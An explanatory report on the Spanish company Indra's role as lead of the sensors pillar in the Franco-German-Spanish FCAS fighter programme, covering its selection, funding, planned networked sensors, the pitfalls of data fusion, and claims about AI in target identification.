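# Indra's leadership of the FCAS sensors pillar in Phase 1B

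## What did Indra lead in FCAS, and how did it get the role?

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS, or SCAF in French) was a French, German and Spanish programme to build a crewed fighter, a family of uncrewed aircraft to fly with it, and a network to connect them. France and Germany launched it in 2017, and Spain joined in 2019. The partners wanted the new fighter to replace the French Rafale and the German and Spanish Eurofighters from about 2040. AFP's *Merz, Macron agree to halt FCAS fighter jet plan* (2026) reported that Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron abandoned the shared fighter in June 2026, though a German official said the network at the core of the programme would continue.

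Indra, a Spanish technology and defence electronics company, led the design of the sensors that the fighter and the uncrewed aircraft would carry. It did this under two contracts, one for a concept study in 2020 (Phase 1A) and one for a much larger technology phase from December 2022 (Phase 1B). Its main partners were Thales of France and a German consortium, the Future Combat Mission System (FCMS). Thales had already built the Rafale's radar, which is the main reason the choice of Indra needed defending.

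### The programme and its pillars

A July 2020 report by the French Senate described FCAS as two circles, one inside the other. The inner circle was the Next Generation Weapon System (NGWS), made up of the New Generation Fighter (NGF), the remote carriers and the combat cloud. Remote carriers are uncrewed aircraft, weighing from a few kilograms to several tonnes, that could jam or decoy enemy defences, scout ahead, or strike. The combat cloud is the network and shared computing meant to connect them all. The outer circle held later versions of the Rafale, satellites, tankers, radar aircraft and ships, which the air forces and navies would already own. The senators thought the cloud and the connections probably contributed at least as much to the system's value as the fighter and its engine, and they wanted France to watch the cloud and sensor work very closely.

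The partners divided the work into "pillars", each with a lead company. Phase 1A began in February 2020 with five of them: fighter, engine, remote carriers, cloud, and a simulation pillar to keep the rest consistent. Sensors and stealth came in later that year. For Phase 1B, Airbus (2022), in a joint announcement with the other contractors, gave this division:

| Area of work | Prime, or joint contractors | Main partners |
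|---|---|---|
| Fighter (NGF) | Dassault Aviation (France) | Airbus (Germany and Spain) |
| Fighter engine | Eumet, a 50/50 venture of Safran (France) and MTU (Germany) | ITP Aero (Spain) |
| Remote carriers | Airbus (Germany) | MBDA (France), Satnus (Spain) |
| Combat cloud | Airbus (Germany) | Thales (France), Indra (Spain) |
| Sensors | Indra (Spain) | Thales (France), FCMS (Germany) |
| Stealth | Airbus (Spain) | Dassault (France), Airbus (Germany) |
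| Overall consistency and demonstrations | Airbus, Dassault, Indra | none |
| Simulation | Airbus, Dassault, Indra | none |
| Common working environment | Airbus, Dassault, Indra, Eumet | none |

### From national coordinator to sensor lead

Indra entered FCAS in late August 2019, when the Spanish defence ministry picked it to coordinate all of Spain's industrial work on the programme, not just sensors. Dassault held the same job for France and Airbus for Germany. Airbus had expected to get the Spanish role too, and its chief executive, Guillaume Faury, flew to Spain to argue against the decision. He told the newspaper *El Confidencial* that Indra made sensors and equipment but had no capability in aircraft, drones or satellites. To design a car, Faury said, "you want a carmaker", not someone who makes wheels or computers.

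The ministry stood by its choice. Its official Ángel Olivares replied, according to AFP's *Airbus irked by Spain's choice of fighter jet partner* (2019), that this was no passing decision and that Indra would have to work with Airbus and everyone else. Olivares also complained that Spain counted for less and less inside Airbus, where it held 4 percent of the shares against 12 percent each for France and Germany. This probably explains much of the decision, since a government that felt it was losing influence over Airbus had an obvious reason to want another company involved. Indra instead attributed its appointment to its capabilities in defence systems, its experience of international programmes and its suitability as a coordinator.

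By November 2019 Indra wanted to lead a technical area as well. Meta-Defense's *Spaniard Indra wants to lead the Electronic Warfare component of the FCAS* (2019) described a bid for electronic warfare, which involves detecting, jamming and deceiving an enemy's radars and radios. Indra eventually got the wider sensors role, the outline of which was public by July 2020. That month Revista Española de Defensa (2020), the Spanish defence ministry's magazine, listed the six Spanish companies that had signed a protocol on the programme. Indra was national coordinator and Spain's industrial lead for sensors, cloud and simulation, while Airbus's Spanish arm took the fighter and stealth.

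Thales and the four FCMS companies had worked since February 2019 on the Joint Concept Study, a €65 million Franco-German study of what the whole system should look like. Thales was in the French team and the FCMS companies were in the German one. Indra became a contractor to the study only in July 2020, through an amendment reported in Mönch's *Position as National Coordinator to Champion and Direct Spanish Interests*. The French Senate likewise described Indra as joining FCMS and Thales in the sensors pillar, which Indra would lead.

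France's defence procurement agency, the DGA, signed the first contract for all three countries on 23 November 2020, with Indra as leader of the consortium. Thales (2020) announced a one-year concept study, which the parties could extend by six months. The companies were to develop concepts, outline future sensor architectures and advance the underlying technologies. Jennings, in *FCAS progresses with award of sensor contract*, noted that the contract covered sensors for the remote carriers as well as the fighter. Two weeks later Airbus's Spanish arm got some consolation when it was named national lead for the New Generation Fighter. Jennings, in *Airbus Spain named national lead for New Generation Fighter*, quoted an Airbus statement that this completed Spain's entry "as an equal nation", ten months after it began.

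After two more years, the DGA awarded the Phase 1B contract on 15 December 2022, and the companies announced it the next day. In February 2023, FCMS received its commission for core elements of the sensor network, according to EDR Magazine's *FCAS sensor network takes off* (2023). The three sensor partners held their kick-off in March at Indra's new project headquarters. Thales said the work would start from the common vision of Phase 1A, settle the architecture of the networked sensor suite (which the partners called NSDAS) and develop its critical components. The partners expected full development, a separate step, to begin in 2028.

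### What the role covered

Indra was the international lead for sensors and held several other roles at the same time. TEDAE, the Spanish defence industry association, published Indra's own list of them in December 2022. Indra was the national lead for the combat cloud, heading Spain's part of the work while Airbus in Germany was the prime. With Dassault and Airbus, it co-led two cross-programme areas, one to define and select the architecture of the NGWS as a whole and the other to run demonstrations and validation at that level. It also helped set up a secure digital workspace for classified material and remained national coordinator, responsible for bringing Spanish firms, universities and research centres into the programme.

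Indra's authority as prime was limited. A prime signs for its pillar, directs the common design and answers to the customer for the result. But the three countries set the requirements, Dassault led the aircraft that had to carry the sensors, and Airbus led the network that had to move their data. The sensor companies said at the outset that they would have to settle integration with those two pillars. Questions about the system as a whole went to the areas where Indra was one of three equal contractors.

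Inside the pillar, Thales and FCMS were more than suppliers. The French Senate stressed that a main partner in FCAS is not an ordinary subcontractor. For example, MBDA on remote carriers and Thales on the cloud could both deal directly with the DGA without going through their prime contractor. The Senate recorded no such right for the sensors pillar. Still, when Hensoldt, the best-known member of FCMS, announced its sensor work in 2023, it named the DGA, not Indra, as the body that had awarded the contract. The kick-off announcement does not specify who would design which radar or camera, so it is unclear how far Indra could overrule its partners on a technical choice.

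Both partners were substantial. Thales had sales of €17.6 billion in 2022, more than four times Indra's €3.9 billion, and it worked on the combat cloud too. FCMS pooled four German companies:

- Hensoldt, a former Airbus division that makes radars, electronic warfare equipment and optronics (sensors for visible and infrared light)
- Diehl Defence, a missile maker
- ESG, an electronic systems and logistics company
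- Rohde & Schwarz, an electronics company

According to the French Senate, the members of FCMS felt wronged when Airbus received the lead on both remote carriers and the cloud, and they pressed for a larger part in the programme.

### The money

The Phase 1B contract of December 2022 was worth €3.2 billion and covered about three and a half years of work by all the companies on all the pillars. *Boosting the FCAS* (Revista Española de Defensa, 2023) put Phase 1B at some €8 billion through 2028, with more than €3 billion for a first stretch of about 36 months. The €3.2 billion is therefore the first instalment of the €8 billion, which also covers the later years of demonstrations. In its announcement, Indra called those later years Phase 2 and said they would run to 2029, ending with test flights.

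The third figure comes from Indra, which expected more than €600 million over three years for all its roles, including sensors, cloud, architecture and simulation. If all of that came out of the €3.2 billion contract, Indra's share was a little under a fifth.

None of these totals isolates the sensors pillar. The French Senate's breakdown of Phase 1A doesn't include sensors, which had not yet joined. It divided €155 million into roughly €90 million for the fighter, €20 million for remote carriers, €18 million for the engine and €15 million for the cloud. EDR Magazine's *Hensoldt receives 100 million Euro contract* (2023) reported that Hensoldt's contract was worth about €100 million and paid for demonstrators in radar, self-protection electronics and optronics, and for the networking of sensors. Hensoldt was one of four companies in one of the pillar's three national groups, so its €100 million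 can't reliably be scaled up to a total for the pillar. Indra's €600 million is not the sensor budget either.

Each country was to pay 33 percent of the cost, and its industry was to receive an equivalent share of the work. A third of €3.2 billion is about €1.07 billion, so Indra alone would have taken more than half of Spain's share. A third of €8 billion is about €2.7 billion, close to the €2.5 billion that Spain's defence minister, Margarita Robles, said the government had committed. This split applied to the programme as a whole, so individual pillars did not have to be divided equally. In the engine pillar, for example, France and Germany each owned half of the lead company, and Spain's ITP Aero was a partner.

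### Was Indra the right choice for sensors?

Splitting the money into thirds fits poorly with the FCAS partners' stated rule for choosing leaders. Under this rule, which they called "best athlete", the company that leads a field should have already proved itself there in earlier programmes, rather than be hoping to learn the trade and win new markets. The partners adopted the rule with the A400M in mind, a European military transport aircraft whose costs and schedule had run out of control.

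When the DGA signed the sensor contract in November 2020, Meta-Defense's *Spanish Indra will lead the “Sensors” section of the FCAS program* discussed whether this was good news. It argued that partners in a joint programme expect their own industry and science to gain from what their taxpayers spend, so once Spain had made Indra its champion, a pillar for Indra was "perfectly expected, and even logical". In other words, Indra got the role because it was Spanish. The article compared Indra with Thales, whose RBE2 radar was already flying on the Rafale. The RBE2 has an active electronically scanned array, an antenna that steers its beam electronically instead of turning a dish. Dassault Aviation, the Rafale's manufacturer, advertises that the radar can track many aircraft at once through heavy jamming while mapping the ground for low flight. Thales had also designed SPECTRA, the Rafale's self-protection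 system, with the missile maker MBDA. If "best athlete" meant choosing the most capable company, Thales had the better claim.

Indra's defenders can point to its experience with combat aircraft and sensors. The company belonged to the team that developed the Eurofighter and still updates it, as its chief executive, Ignacio Mataix, often pointed out. In August 2020 it became co-lead with Hensoldt on a new version of the Eurofighter's Captor-E radar, which also has an electronically scanned array, for about 130 German and Spanish aircraft. EGE, a French school of economic warfare, credits Indra with taking market share from Thales, notably in radars. Meta-Defense itself had written in 2019 that Europe had no undisputed leader in electronic warfare, so that field was more open than radar. Even the criticism from Faury, the Airbus chief, helps Indra a little, because he objected to a sensor company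 coordinating an aircraft programme but did not dispute Indra's 'sensor company' label.

Most of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The Captor-E role came a year after Spain had chosen Indra and a month after the French Senate had recorded it as the future sensor lead, so it cannot have been the reason for either decision. The radar award to Airbus was worth almost $3 billion, and more than half of that went to Hensoldt, according to SDQuébec's *Spain's Indra gets a key role in new Eurofighter radar development* (2020). Installation was still years away, while the RBE2 was already in squadron service. Radar sales in general show little about a company's ability to design a fighter radar. Meta-Defense contrasted Indra's limited role in electronic warfare with that of the makers of SPECTRA and of the Eurofighter's self-protection suite, and it expected FCAS to turn Indra into the European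 reference in the field. That is nearly the opposite of the "best athlete" principle, which rewards a company for expertise it already has.

The record shows that Indra was a competent choice, but not that it was the strongest one. The balance between the three countries most likely decided the matter. France had the fighter and half of the engine, while Germany had the other half of the engine, the remote carriers and the cloud. If Thales had taken sensors, Spain's only pillar would have been stealth, held through Airbus, where Madrid felt its influence shrinking. The French Senate said that the allocation of leads reflected a partly political balance of power, and that a partner's wish to build up new skills, which it counted among Spain's aims, could clash with "best athlete". *2040, l'odyssée du SCAF* (Le Gleut and Conway-Mouret, 2020), the summary of the Senate rapporteurs' inquiry,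 still asked France to uphold "best athlete" for the life of the programme and, in the next recommendation, to strengthen Spain's position on sensors.

Sensors were not unique in this. German objections to Safran's lead on the engine had led, after months of delay, to a jointly owned company. Choosing Indra also had less of a downside than a direct comparison with Thales suggests, because Thales stayed in the pillar as a main partner. The programme kept access to the engineers behind the RBE2, although they were not in charge.

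## What sensors were planned for the fighter and the remote carriers?

NSDAS, the partners' planned sensor suite, was one set of equipment spread across all the aircraft in the NGWS. In their joint announcement of March 2023, Thales, Indra and FCMS described it as a suite of "networked and distributed sensors, defensive aids and attack systems" for the fighter and for several types of remote carrier. It covered four kinds of equipment:

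- radio-frequency (RF) sensors, such as radar and passive radio receivers
- optronic sensors, such as infrared cameras
- defensive aids, which warn of an attack and help to defeat it
- non-kinetic effectors, such as jammers, which disrupt an enemy without hitting anything

The partners didn't explain what they meant by "attack systems". The only effectors they mentioned were non-kinetic, so the phrase probably refers to electronic attack, not missiles.

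Settling the architecture in Phase 1B meant deciding which sensors would go on which aircraft and how they would work together. The critical components to develop were for the RF and optronic sensors. Hensoldt expected several technology demonstrators by 2025, according to EDR Magazine. Full development was to start in 2028, and the NGWS was to reach initial operational capability in 2040, when the first units could use it. Indra's timetable, which TEDAE published, put the first flight demonstrations around 2028, so development would have started before the test flights finished in 2029.

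Neither the companies nor the three governments have published the sensors' models, ranges, frequencies or power, or how many of each an aircraft would carry. But physics and existing equipment show much about what each kind of sensor could contribute.

### How the sensors work

A radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes, which gives the distance to an object as well as its direction. An electronically scanned radar, like the Rafale's RBE2, steers its beam with a panel of many small antenna elements. The beam goes straight ahead when the elements transmit in step, but if each lags slightly behind its neighbour, the waves add up in a slanted direction. For example, with elements half a wavelength apart, a lag of a quarter of a cycle turns the beam by 30°. Because nothing has to move, the radar can redirect its beam almost instantly and track one aircraft while it searches for others.

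Indra already had a radar of this type for ground-based air defence, the MTR-10, which Revista Española de Defensa (2026) said the company had been developing for more than a decade. Sea Fire, a French naval radar that uses the same technology, watches the sky, looks for incoming missiles and guides the ship's own missiles at the same time, according to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces. It needs four fixed panels to see in every direction because a panel works less well the further its beam points to the side. At 60° off centre, a panel presents only half its area to the target.

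A single sensor panel in a fighter's nose can't cover the area behind the aircraft, and FCMS wanted coverage in every direction. In November 2020 it was calling its concept the "4π Meta Sensor Effector System", as Jennings reported in *Future Combat Mission System consortium charts FCAS progress*. In geometry, 4π is the measure of a full sphere of directions. FCMS expected to use electronically scanned radars and "distributed apertures", which are sensor openings at several points on the aircraft.

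Radar's main weakness is that it reveals the aircraft using it. A passive receiver transmits nothing and instead detects the enemy's radar and radio signals. It can often identify the type of radar from its frequency and pulse pattern. It can usually detect a radar from further away than the radar can detect the aircraft, because the signal only has to reach the receiver, while the radar needs an echo that is still strong enough after the return trip. The main drawbacks are that a single receiver can find a transmitter's direction but not immediately its distance, and that it detects nothing if the enemy isn't transmitting.

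Infrared sensors also transmit nothing, but they detect heat, so they can find an aircraft that has switched off its radar. Infrared wavelengths are thousands of times shorter than those of a typical fighter radar, which lets a small lens measure direction very precisely. Cloud and moisture shorten the sensors' range, and like radio receivers, they don't measure distance on their own. A laser can measure the distance, but it requires the aircraft to transmit.

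Passive sensors fit one of the partners' earliest aims, which was to avoid detection. When the partners signed the Phase 1A contract in 2020, Thales said the sensors would contribute to the system's "ability to operate without being detected". Indra's plans for Phase 1B also included making the mission sensors harder to detect.

Defensive aids use many of the same receivers. They warn the crew that a radar has locked on or a missile is coming, and can then release decoys or start jamming. A jammer transmits noise or false echoes into the enemy's receiver and works best at close range. For example, a jammer 10 km from a radar needs only a hundredth of the power of one 100 km away to deliver the same signal strength, if both have the same antenna and the radar is equally sensitive in both directions. A small aircraft that can get near the radar may therefore jam it as well as a fighter carrying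 a much more powerful jammer.

### One antenna for several jobs

*Thinking in terms of a "system of systems"*, a chapter of the French Senate's 2020 report, listed innovations FCAS needed, including antennas that combine radar, listening, communication and electronic warfare. FCMS also expected individual sensors and effectors to do several tasks in parallel. Indra called these "multifunction sensors" and said Phase 1B would develop them further.

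Sharing an antenna makes sense because the jobs overlap. An aircraft has to detect and jam an enemy radar at the frequencies that radar uses, which may be close to those of its own radar. An electronically scanned panel can send a radar pulse, listen for other transmitters and then send a jamming signal with the same elements. Sharing also saves room in the aircraft's skin and helps preserve its stealth, because every opening or change of material there can reflect radar waves.

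Rohde & Schwarz's *Future Combat Mission System* describes electronically scanned antennas for the data links, built into the outer shells of the aircraft and operating between 5 and 50 GHz. That range is for communications, so we can't infer from it what frequencies the radars or receivers would have used.

The disadvantage is that a panel can't easily detect a faint signal at the frequency it is jamming, and power used for one task isn't available for another. One fault could also disable the radar, the receiver and the jammer together. FCMS therefore paired multifunction sensors with "suitable resource management", software that assigns each antenna's tasks from moment to moment. The partners haven't said how many functions they managed to combine in one antenna, or whether the fighter would still have needed separate antennas.

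### What a remote carrier can hold

A remote carrier has less room, power and money for sensors than a fighter, but carrier types differ greatly. Airbus' *Future Combat Air System* says one A400M transport could release up to 50 small carriers or 12 heavy ones.

Heavy remote carriers come closest to a fighter. At the 2024 Farnborough air show, Airbus exhibited a full-scale mock-up of a stealthy carrier with internal bays for weapons and sensors. AIN's *Heavy and Light Remote Carriers on Show by Airbus and Diehl Defence* (2024) explained that aircraft of this class cost so much that they are expected to survive several missions, while light carriers are expendable. Janes (2022) reported on earlier Airbus concept art, which was not a specification for NSDAS. That concept had three interchangeable radar payloads, for air targets, ground targets and electronic attack, and its weapons bay could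 also hold jamming pods. It was less ambitious than a multifunction antenna because crews would choose the payload before the mission instead of switching tasks in flight.

The light carriers were much more limited. MBDA was designing one that weighed about 400 kg and was 4 metres long, with roughly an hour of useful flying time, according to AIN's *FCAS Expendable Remote Carrier On Course For 2029 Demo* (2023). Its possible payloads included intelligence sensors, electronic warfare equipment, communications relays and weapons. Diehl's Feanix was smaller, at under 300 kg. Size and weight limit the radar that aircraft this small can carry.

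Antenna size matters most. The width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. At a wavelength of 3 cm, a common textbook value for fighter radars, a 60 cm antenna gives a beam about 3° wide and a 20 cm antenna gives one about 9° wide. The wider beam makes it harder to separate two aircraft flying close together. The smaller antenna also cuts the radar's detection range for a given target to about a third, even with the same power and observation time.

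Power has a weaker effect, because radar range grows only with the fourth root of power. A radar with a sixteenth of the power still has half the range, if everything else stays the same. But a light carrier would probably have both a smaller antenna and less power, and it has less room for the cooling that transmitters need. Passive receivers and infrared cameras are easier to fit because they don't transmit.

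Cost was the other constraint. The expendable carriers had to be cheap enough to use in large numbers, so they couldn't each have a fighter's sensors. Carriers lost over enemy territory could also give away their technology, and the French Senate noted that MBDA's small carriers might carry a self-destruct charge for this reason. The practical solution was to divide the work, with one carrier sensing, another jamming and a third relaying messages. AIN pointed out that this would also confuse the enemy, who couldn't tell from the outside which carrier was doing what.

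Janes (2023) reported that the final size of MBDA's light carrier would depend on whether it had to fit inside the fighter's weapons bay. Until the partners decided this, the sensor designers couldn't know exactly how much space they had.

### How the partners divided the work

Only the German side published a breakdown by company. The tasks in the table come from the FCMS announcement that EDR Magazine carried in February 2023 and Hensoldt's announcement three days later.

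| Company | Published role in the sensors pillar |
|---|---|
| Indra | Overall management; no breakdown of its technical work |
| Thales | Main partner for France; no breakdown of its technical work |
| Hensoldt | Sensor technology, data fusion, electronic warfare and networking; leadership of FCMS and a part in the central architecture work |
| Diehl Defence | Imaging sensors to locate and target objects; remote carrier concepts |
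| ESG | Sensor architecture, resource management, networking, simulation and flight tests |
| Rohde & Schwarz | Jam-resistant, hard-to-detect data links and encryption |

Hensoldt had the broadest role of the four, with demonstrators covering nearly all the sensor families in NSDAS. ESG's resource management was essential to the multifunction antennas because it set the rules for sharing them. Rohde & Schwarz worked mostly on communications, and FCMS described its contribution as an enabler for the combat cloud.

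Diehl studied carrier concepts within FCMS but also designed light carriers of its own. One of its managers told Janes that its Light Attack Remote Carrier, a 250 to 350 kg vehicle with surveillance sensors and a warhead, was separate from the official remote carrier pillar. Diehl also paid for its light carrier studies itself and launched Feanix as a product, so neither vehicle is good evidence of what NSDAS would have contained.

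Indra brought in outside researchers in Spain. At an event in June 2025 it presented 17 projects by 14 companies, universities and research centres, some on the combat cloud and some on sensors. Atalayar's *Indra presents 17 disruptive projects from the NGWS/FCAS programme* named the sensor participants, among them Sensia, Anteral, Beamagine and three universities, but gave no details of their devices. The list doesn't show which parts of the sensor suite Indra kept for itself.

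### Why spread the sensors over several aircraft?

The partners said that sharing sensors across aircraft would improve the performance of each sensor and non-kinetic effector. They gave no figures, but the benefit is easy to calculate in the simple case of locating a radar from its signals.

Suppose an aircraft detects an enemy radar 100 km away and measures its direction with an error of 1°, or about 1.75 km sideways at that distance. The measurement doesn't show how far along the line the radar is, so it could be 50 km or 150 km away. If a second aircraft, also 100 km from the radar, measures the direction from a different position, the radar should be where the two lines cross.

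How well this works depends on the angle between the lines. If both receivers have independent errors of typical size ε, the typical error in the distance from either aircraft is approximately

range error = d × ε × √(1 + cos²θ) / sin θ

where d is the distance to the radar, θ is the angle at which the lines cross, and ε is in radians (1° is about 0.0175). If the lines cross at 90°, the range error is about 1.75 km. If they cross at 20°, it is about 7 km, because two nearly parallel lines slide a long way past each other when either one turns slightly.

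The aircraft would have to be about 141 km apart for their lines to cross at 90° and about 35 km apart for 20°. If they were only 2 km apart, the lines would cross at about 1°, and the error given by the formula would be larger than the distance to the radar. Two receivers on the same aircraft would give an even larger error. A single aircraft can still get a range by measuring again from a new position, but that takes time and works poorly if the radar moves or switches off. A remote carrier well away from the fighter could provide the second line immediately.

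Infrared sensors benefit from the same geometry. Radar can benefit in a different way, with one aircraft transmitting while others only receive the echoes. The transmitting aircraft still reveals itself, but it could be uncrewed, which could let the fighter stay hidden.

These gains depend on the aircraft exchanging their measurements, which an enemy would try hard to prevent. The French Senate said FCAS had to keep working even if it lost all its connections. The fighter would therefore still have needed good sensors of its own, however many carriers flew with it.

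## How was the data to be combined, and what was AI meant to do?

Spreading sensors over several aircraft only helps if software can combine what they measure. Engineers call this data fusion: turning measurements from several sensors into one estimate of what is present, where it is and how it moves. The FCAS partners haven't published their design, but most fusion systems go through the same six steps:

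1. A radar, receiver or camera on one aircraft detects a signal that stands out from the noise. A sensitive setting finds fainter objects but also gives more false alarms.
2. Software matches detections that come from the same object. It predicts where each known object should be by now and accepts detections within a margin around that point.
3. It combines the matched detections into a track, which is a running estimate of position, speed and direction, with a figure for the likely error.
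4. It identifies the object from evidence such as its shape, its heat, its radar signals and whether it answers an electronic friend-or-foe challenge.
5. The aircraft shares its detections or tracks with the others. Detections preserve more information, but tracks take up much less of the data link.
6. Software re-tasks the sensors to fill the gaps, for example by sending a remote carrier with a camera towards an unidentified radar contact.

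An early mistake carries through the later steps. If the software matches detections from two aircraft to one track, the speed will be wrong and the identification will mix the features of both.

### What combining gains, and how it goes wrong

Suppose the fighter and a remote carrier both estimate how far north an enemy aircraft is, with typical errors of 300 m and 400 m. If the errors are independent, the best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its typical error. The combined error σ is then

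1/σ² = 1/300² + 1/400², so σ = 240 m

The fighter's estimate gets 64 percent of the weight and the carrier's gets 36 percent. The combined estimate is better than either alone, so even the poorer sensor is worth including.

Suppose the fighter's report, with its 300 m error, reaches a third aircraft twice, once directly and once through a carrier that relays it. If the software treats the copies as independent, it calculates an error of 300/√2, or about 212 m. The second copy contains nothing new, so the real error is still 300 m. Nine copies would reduce the calculated error to 100 m without improving the position estimate.

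Because of this false confidence, when the carrier's own 400 m report arrives, the software gives it only 22 percent of the weight and calculates an error of 187 m for the combined position, while the real error is about 250 m. If the software matches detections to a track when they fall within three typical errors of it, the matching margin also shrinks, from 900 m to about 640 m. The software would then reject a new detection of the same aircraft 700 m from the track, and the crew might see two aircraft where there is one.

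Networks therefore have to keep track of where data came from. If each report is labelled with its sensor and the time of measurement, the software can discard copies. This gets harder once an aircraft has merged several reports into a track, because the receiver can't easily remove one. Covariance intersection, a cautious method, allows for any amount of overlap between two estimates. In this example it gives the correct 300 m for the two copies, but it also gives 300 m for the two independent reports, when combining them should give 240 m. The problem extends beyond radar tracks. A report on AI by NATO's chief scientist listed automatic detection of "circular reporting" among the things missing from current operational processes.

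Delay adds another error. An aircraft flying at 300 m/s covers 600 m in two seconds, more than twice the 240 m error above. Software can correct for a known delay by projecting the track forward, but this works poorly when the aircraft turns. In a 5 g turn, the aircraft would be about 100 m from the projected position after two seconds and nearly 400 m after four.

The correction also requires the clocks on different aircraft to agree. If they differ by a tenth of a second, this target's calculated position shifts by 30 m. Receivers that locate a radar by comparing when its pulse reaches each aircraft need much better timing, because radio waves travel 300 m in a microsecond. *Airborne Sensor Technology and Networked Reconnaissance Systems*, from the German radar research institute Fraunhofer FHR, names synchronisation and coordinated management of the sensors' resources as key technologies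 for such networks.

Jamming can affect the sensors and the data links. Noise can prevent a radar from measuring a target's distance, and false echoes can produce tracks of aircraft that don't exist. A second viewpoint helps because a false echo that looks right from one direction often appears in the wrong place from another. But if the enemy jams the links, each aircraft has to rely on its own picture. When the links return, the software has to merge pictures that now differ and may contain some of the same earlier reports.

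The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) shows that networked sensing can work despite these problems. Ships and aircraft share radar measurements instead of finished tracks, and each runs the same fusion software on them, which avoids much of the double counting. This produces one set of tracks, so a ship can fire at a target its own radar hasn't detected. The Navy held the first critical experiment at sea in 1990. FCAS faced a harder task, because small remote carriers have little power to spare and a stealth aircraft has to limit its transmissions.

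### Where the sensors pillar ended and the combat cloud began

The sensors pillar, under Indra, was to collect the data, and the combat cloud, under Airbus, was to move it between aircraft. Indra said in 2020 that the distributed sensors would use capabilities provided by the cloud. Sources place data fusion in both pillars. Shephard's *German industry teams up to develop sensors for FCAS fighter* listed it among Hensoldt's tasks in the sensors pillar, while Airbus said the cloud would itself capture, share, fuse and process data from all connected platforms.

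The partners haven't published the interface between the sensors pillar and the cloud. The sensors pillar would probably turn the measurements of the NGWS's own sensors into tracks, which the cloud would then combine with information from satellites, ships and older aircraft. Mönch's *Diehl Aviation powers next-generation avionics for Europe's FCAS fighter program* describes an onboard computing platform that could host everything from flight control to sensor fusion, so the fusion software might have run on hardware that neither pillar designed.

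The boundary between Indra's work and Airbus's mattered because the same measurement could be counted twice. Suppose the fighter's software uses a measurement from a remote carrier to improve a track, and the carrier sends the same measurement to the cloud. If the cloud combines the two, it counts that measurement twice. To prevent this, Indra's team would have had to label every track with its origin, time and likely error, and Airbus's team would have had to preserve those labels even when the links were short of capacity. Accuracy also depended on how quickly Airbus's network delivered the data, so each team could have blamed the other if a test produced a wrong position.

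Indra and Thales worked on both the sensors and the cloud, but FCMS, whose member Hensoldt had the data fusion task, was not a main partner in the cloud. Hensoldt expected demonstrators by the end of 2025, but they were to include only "first networking approaches". The distributed system was left for later phases, when the hardest questions about the boundary between sensors and cloud would probably have come up.

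### What the companies said AI would do

"AI" can mean several things in this field. *Information Fusion for Defence* (2024) uses the term broadly, for fusion based on either mathematical models or learning from data. By that definition, the weighted average above could be part of an AI system. In the narrower sense of machine learning, AI is most obviously useful for identification, where software learns from examples to recognise a vehicle in an image or a radar from its pulses. The FCAS announcements rarely make clear which sense they use.

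Indra was most specific about the combat cloud. In the December 2022 text that TEDAE published, Indra said that AI, big data and edge computing would turn the cloud's information into knowledge, allowing the aircraft to fight together. Edge computing means processing data on or near the aircraft that collected it. A carrier could report a vehicle in a short message instead of sending the video, and it could keep working if it lost its links. Revista Española de Defensa, the Spanish defence ministry's magazine, made a similar claim for FCAS as a whole, writing that the same three technologies would support a digital environment connecting the aircraft with ground vehicles and ships.

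The companies in the sensors pillar promised much less. When Thales, Indra and FCMS began Phase 1B in March 2023, they announced "functional, algorithmic and technological developments" but mentioned AI only in the standard paragraph about Thales. Thomas Müller, Hensoldt's chief executive, had come closest to making an AI claim for the sensors a month earlier, when he spoke for FCMS. Shephard quoted him as saying that the next air combat system needed "AI-based data analysis", but he didn't specify what it would analyse.

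Later statements have the same problem. Indra (2025) included AI among the technologies in the 17 Spanish research projects it presented that June, but it listed the technologies for sensor and cloud projects together. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Indra and BSC forge partnership* described an agreement to cooperate on research into AI, supercomputing and quantum technologies, which it called especially relevant to FCAS, but it reported no results.

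Two related efforts outside the pillar were more concrete. Indra Group leads SCEPTER, an EU-funded project on multifunction antennas that plans to use AI to manage their use of the radio spectrum. This is close to what NSDAS needed for its own antennas. Savage reported in *Germany selects consortium to deliver AI backbone for FCAS* that Germany had ordered a national AI platform on which the partners in every FCAS pillar could develop software, including software to evaluate sensor data. Rohde & Schwarz named Helsing, a German defence AI company, as one of its partners in what was apparently the consortium chosen to deliver the platform, and said Helsing had experience running AI on board military platforms.

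No named algorithm, test or measured result from the sensors pillar is publicly known. Secrecy could explain this, since publishing a method would help an enemy deceive the system. There is therefore no public evidence of how well the pillar's AI worked, or even how much of it existed.

### Could a crew check the result?

Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE, a German institute that works on defence information systems, have given the most detailed public account of AI for FCAS. Fraunhofer FKIE says the two created an expert panel, the FCAS Forum, to propose ethical and legal limits for the programme's technology. The panel began in 2019.

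Indra and the sensors pillar don't seem to have taken part in the FCAS Forum. The attendance lists in its *Topics & Protocols*, which run from September 2019 to March 2023, include nobody from Indra, Thales or the four FCMS companies, and its *Experts panel* has no Indra member. The first Spanish participant was Colonel Luis Villar, the head of Spain's FCAS office, who attended in October 2021. According to the minutes of that meeting (FCAS Forum, 2021), Spain was having similar discussions, though not yet formal ones, and was very interested in the ethics of target recognition.

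The forum still dealt with the sensors' work. *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (2021), an Airbus presentation to the forum, listed eight uses of AI, including identifying targets and maintaining situational awareness. Airbus hired Fraunhofer FKIE and the company DMI to build a demonstrator for target identification, according to FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence*.

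*FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues, 2023) describes a demonstrator in which an uncrewed aircraft flies ahead of the main force and looks for air-defence vehicles among civilian buildings and traffic. Airbus's recognition software, CeMoreDeep, uses a neural network to extract features from the video and a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, to identify the vehicle. A method called LIME then produces a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected the result. The user can confirm the target, reject it or mark it for further investigation. The video was synthetic, from an Airbus pilot training system, and the paper gives no accuracy figures, so it shows what an interface could look like but not how reliable the recognition would be.

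The target in the scenario was the SA-22, a Russian air-defence system mounted on a heavy four-axle truck. According to the FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility, Minutes of the Meeting* (2021), participants noted that AI could mistake it for a construction vehicle, or that the enemy could disguise it with a coloured tarpaulin. They considered checking the images against intercepted radio signals.

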